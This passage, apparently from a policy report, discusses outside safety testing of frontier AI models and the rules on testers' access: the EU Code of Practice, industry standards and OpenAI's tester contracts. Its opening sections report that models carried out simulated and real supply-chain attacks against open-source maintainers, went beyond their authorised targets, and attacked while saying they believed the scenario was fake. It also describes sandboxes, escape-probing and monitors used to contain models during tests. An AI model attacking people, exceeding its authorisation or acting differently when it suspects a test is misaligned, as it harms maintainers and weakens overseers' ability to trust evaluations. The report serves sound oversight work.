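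Astra's higher figure does not necessarily mean that it was four or five times as willing to break the rules, because completing an attack also takes skill, and Astra is much better at hacking. On the easy challenges in one of Irregular's test sets, Astra succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol might have attempted attacks almost as often and failed. Anthropic avoided this problem in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack by making the break-ins easy, so that the result depended mainly on willingness. None of Anthropic's current models carried out that attack.

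OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave well in most situations and badly in a particular one. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

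Testers can't tell from a simulation how often Astra would attack real people. In every run of Anthropic's simulation where a model did something severely harmful, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right. A model that attacks when it thinks the situation is fake might stop when faced with a real maintainer. But Mythos 5 expressed the same belief while attacking real systems, so testers can't dismiss the simulated attacks as harmless role-play.

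AISI's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because both figures come from models running without them. It is evidence of how the models tend to behave when nothing outside them intervenes. This helps a developer decide whether to give trusted customers looser filters, but is much less useful for estimating the risk from the public product.

### How access changed afterwards

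Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them, with new conditions for every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards:

- The test runs in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester first has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
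- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions set out what the model may and may not do. They tell it not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. These conditions directly address what failed in July. They also make testing more expensive, and a small nonprofit may struggle to meet them without the developer's help.

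Outside testing of OpenAI's models continued after the company announced its review of requests for lowered safeguards. Irregular published results for Astra in September, and AISI again ran tests with safeguards disabled in December. The July incident was probably not why AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1, since nobody else outside the United States had it either.

METR gained more access because of the incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of the company's cases over an initial eight weeks. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have Anthropic's permission to share confidential information.

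## What codes, agreements and contracts say about access

Anthropic set its own conditions for outside hacking tests after the July 2026 incidents and can change them when it likes. Codes and contracts could make access depend less on a developer's choice. The most detailed attempt is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which is backed by a law.

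### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant to cover only the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the Code and following it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act but can show this another way.

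The rules on outside testing are in the safety chapter, which is available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. In the chapter's glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version and its counterparts with "limited or no" safeguards. A signatory therefore can't claim to have assessed the model after testing only the released version.

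Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. Appendix 3.4 requires the same "adequate access" for these evaluators and for signatories' own testing teams. As appropriate, that access includes the model's reasoning, its internal activity, and the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Signatories must also provide engineering support, including help finding refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

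The words "if it exists" mean that a company doesn't have to build a helpful-only model for its testers. OpenAI and Anthropic already make such models, so the exception wouldn't help them. A company without one could offer a model with its filters off and its trained refusals intact. But signatories must also try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. If those attackers could train away the refusals, a test that left them in place wouldn't meet that requirement.

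The Code is less clear about fine-tuning. It lists fine-tuning among the ways to bring out a model's full ability, and it requires outside evaluations to meet the same standard as internal ones. An evaluator could argue that this implies permission to fine-tune, but a company could reply that fine-tuning isn't on the list of what evaluators should get, and that its own staff can do the training. That list does include gradients, the signals that guide changes to a model's weights during training, but only "as appropriate".

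The Code also requires that evaluators get enough time, and gives at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The longest outside test with a published length took about 21 calendar days, or 15 business days, and some tests since the Code came out have taken less than two weeks. This doesn't prove a breach, because 20 business days is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

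Under the Code, a company can skip outside testing in two situations. In the first, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must create no materially different danger. Refusals could lower a model's scores enough that it wrongly appears to qualify. The company must run these benchmarks to the Code's standard for bringing out a model's abilities, which should prevent this if done properly.

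In the second situation, the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must also be financially independent of the company. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline. One paid test would hardly make a tester dependent, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer might not qualify.

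### Testing after release

After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This duty is firmer than the one for tests before release, where "as appropriate" qualifies the list of versions. However, the company publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and can give fewer of them access to the version with the fewest safeguards than to the ordinary one. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

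Evaluators therefore have their clearest claim to a helpful-only model after launch, when their findings can no longer delay the release. The findings could still matter a good deal, because a signatory that judges the risk unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The Code also bars companies from training models on these evaluators' tests without permission, and from retaliating against them for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately endanger the public, misuse confidential user data or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

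Signatories must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on the access they gave outside evaluators. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. Many public system cards lack these details. The Code may not make them public either, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

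### What changed between the drafts

The drafters had considered stronger language in their second draft, which would have required companies to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with enough time, engineering support and computing power. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) dates that draft to 19 December 2024 and describes a debate overshadowed by conflicting interests and growing political pressure.

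That summary of the draft comes from *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lists as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary. Microsoft objected that the draft's demands went far beyond current norms, under which companies gave selected assessors access with strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

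The third draft of the code followed on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, a European consumer organisation. In its response, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to drop their emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. Microsoft also argued that outside assessment should be optional because the AI Act lets companies choose internal or external testing, the science was immature and expert assessors were few.

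Microsoft proposed encouraging outside tests before release only when the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available.

The final text replaced "non-restrictive" access with "adequate" access, and it requires companies to provide deeper access to a model's internals only where appropriate. It still requires outside testing, but its two exemptions closely resemble Microsoft's first and third conditions. The drafters did not adopt the second, so a company can't avoid outside tests by pointing to the quality of its own team. The resemblance is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because many other groups also commented and the exemptions may already have been in the third draft.

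Neither submission mentions helpful-only models, which need only black-box access. Microsoft's objections were to compulsory testing and to the depth of access.

### What happens if a company refuses

The Code is only one way to comply with the AI Act, so a signatory that breaks it has not automatically broken the law. But the signatory would have to show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. The Commission's power to enforce those duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

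Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the company's documents leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention helpful-only versions, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to include them. Under Article 101, a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

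These powers belong to the Commission. If a company refused METR or SecureBio a helpful-only model, the tester could complain to the AI Office, but the safety chapter contains no procedure for ordering the company to provide one.

The Commission also needs people who can run the tests. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and cited UK AISI as a model for recruiting. The risk is that the EU has too few testers to use its legal power, while Britain's testers have no such power.

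### Three levels of access

The Code leaves companies and evaluators to work out what "appropriate" access means. Under its glossary, appropriate measures can be best practice (what developers generally accept as best), the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues turned these three standards into three levels of access, each including everything in the previous level.

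| Level | What the tester gets | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best practice | Helpful-only models, checkpoints, raw reasoning, and the ability to switch classifiers on and off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| 2: state of the art | Unfiltered fine-tuning, word probabilities, classifier responses, and control over how the model picks words | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
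| 3: more innovative | Full view of the internals, full access to classifiers, and fine-tuning towards any goal the tester defines | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

The levels also cover what testers know about a model. At the first level, testers get the instructions the developer gives the model before each conversation, a list of dangerous topics in its training data, and the developer's assurances about its own test results. At the second, they also learn how the developer ran those tests, and at the third they get the full internal reports. This information helps testers judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or how it was tested.

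Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only models in the first level, which they consider the minimum for frontier models under the Code. They reason that signatories must provide the version with the fewest safeguards after release, and that providing it before release should cost about as much and be about as risky. That comparison is open to question, because a leak before launch could also expose an unreleased product. But their conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the Code separately lists helpful-only models among the kinds of access evaluators may need before release.

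This is harder to call "best practice" in the Code's sense, which depends on what developers accept, because most of the public evidence that private testers get such models comes from OpenAI. The first level is therefore better read as a reasonable interpretation of what the Code requires than as a description of current practice. The same is true of fine-tuning at the second level.

The team doesn't expect a company to choose the same level for every kind of access. A developer worried about revealing its training methods could share less information and allow deeper access to the model. But some kinds of access can't replace others. A tester who knows everything about the training data may still miss behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning, and a tester who has only a few days can make little use of more access.

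### Standards from evaluators and from industry

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Under this wording, an evaluator testing how much a model could help a weapon-maker could reasonably argue that sufficient access includes a version that doesn't refuse, but a developer could argue that the released version is enough.

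The Forum is more specific about fine-tuning. It recommends letting testers fine-tune a model when users can do so themselves. This would let testers study what paying customers, or people who download an open-weight model, could do. The recommendation doesn't cover a closed model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, even though anyone who stole its weights could train it freely.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in its report on third-party assessments that existing documents and a version representative of the released model may be enough for testers who apply their own methods. It says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". It also says that testers should offer security guarantees, particularly when they receive models with fewer safeguards, and that developers should share only the minimum information necessary.

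One of its reasons is that tests on a representative model reflect real-world abilities rather than accidents of development. A helpful-only version can be less capable than the ordinary one, so the concern is fair, but it is a reason to test both versions, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.

The Frontier Model Forum also allows a company's own staff to do this kind of assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the internal tests. The EU Code would not count such staff as independent external evaluators. The Forum's report describes what member companies do or have considered, and does not set a standard that a company could breach.

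### American agreements

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. CAISI says developers frequently supply it with models that have reduced safeguards, but it has no legal power of its own to make them continue. A company that stopped would lose some goodwill, and perhaps the government's help in finding weaknesses.

The White House did not publish its August 2026 framework for testing models, so outsiders can't check whether it covers versions without safeguards. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The auditor could examine how a company tests its models without running a version that lacks safeguards. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

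Governments can still influence access without legal force, as the White House did that month with its request about UK AISI. Such influence can widen or narrow access, and testers can't rely on it from one model to the next.

| Text | Applies to | Versions without safeguards | Fine-tuning by outsiders | If a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Companies that sign | Required where appropriate, if one exists | Implied at most | It must show compliance with the AI Act another way, and may face a fine |
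| AEF-1 | Those who adopt it | "Sufficient technical access" | Recommended if users can fine-tune | No legal penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Nobody | "May potentially be helpful" | Not mentioned | Nothing to breach |
| CAISI agreements | Companies that sign | Often supplied, according to CAISI | Not stated | CAISI can't compel access |

### What OpenAI's testers may publish

Testers who get a helpful-only model may not be free to report what they find. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with pre-release testers alongside its November 2025 account of outside testing. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after submitting the text to OpenAI and getting written approval. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

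The contracts treat "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with their outputs and any work a tester produces by using them. The term covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. An ordinary pre-release model usually stops being confidential under this definition when OpenAI launches it, if the tester had the same version that was released. A helpful-only model remains confidential after the launch because OpenAI never releases it.

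One of the contract excerpts lifts confidentiality from results of non-commercial research that come from the public version, but explicitly excludes results from versions that were never public. A tester who ran the same biology test on the released version and the helpful-only version would therefore still need OpenAI's approval after the launch to publish the helpful-only score, which better shows what the model can do.

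Under the same excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which remain protected for as long as they are secret. The excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, although the tester must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular tester's contract may differ. After two years, the model would probably be several generations old, and the public would have had no chance to use the result when deciding how far to trust the model.

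Another clause makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester bound by it couldn't reveal without permission that OpenAI had promised a helpful-only model or limited its use.

In practice, OpenAI has approved reports that discuss versions without safeguards, including METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also lists METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1 as work it reviewed before publication, and says testers' pay never depends on their results. This is good evidence that the company does not block everything unwelcome. But readers can see only the reports OpenAI approved, so they can't tell how often it refused approval or how often testers left something out because they expected a refusal.

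The EU Code would limit this power in some cases. If OpenAI gives an evaluator a helpful-only model under the duty that applies after release, its reporting procedure can't normally block publication for more than 30 business days. A contract that required written approval with no time limit would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The Code sets no such limit for tests before release, which are the ones OpenAI's published excerpts cover. Companies must give the AI Office any available evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. They must still tell the Office what access they gave, or have the evaluators do so. The AI Office could therefore learn that a tester had a helpful-only model even if this was never published.
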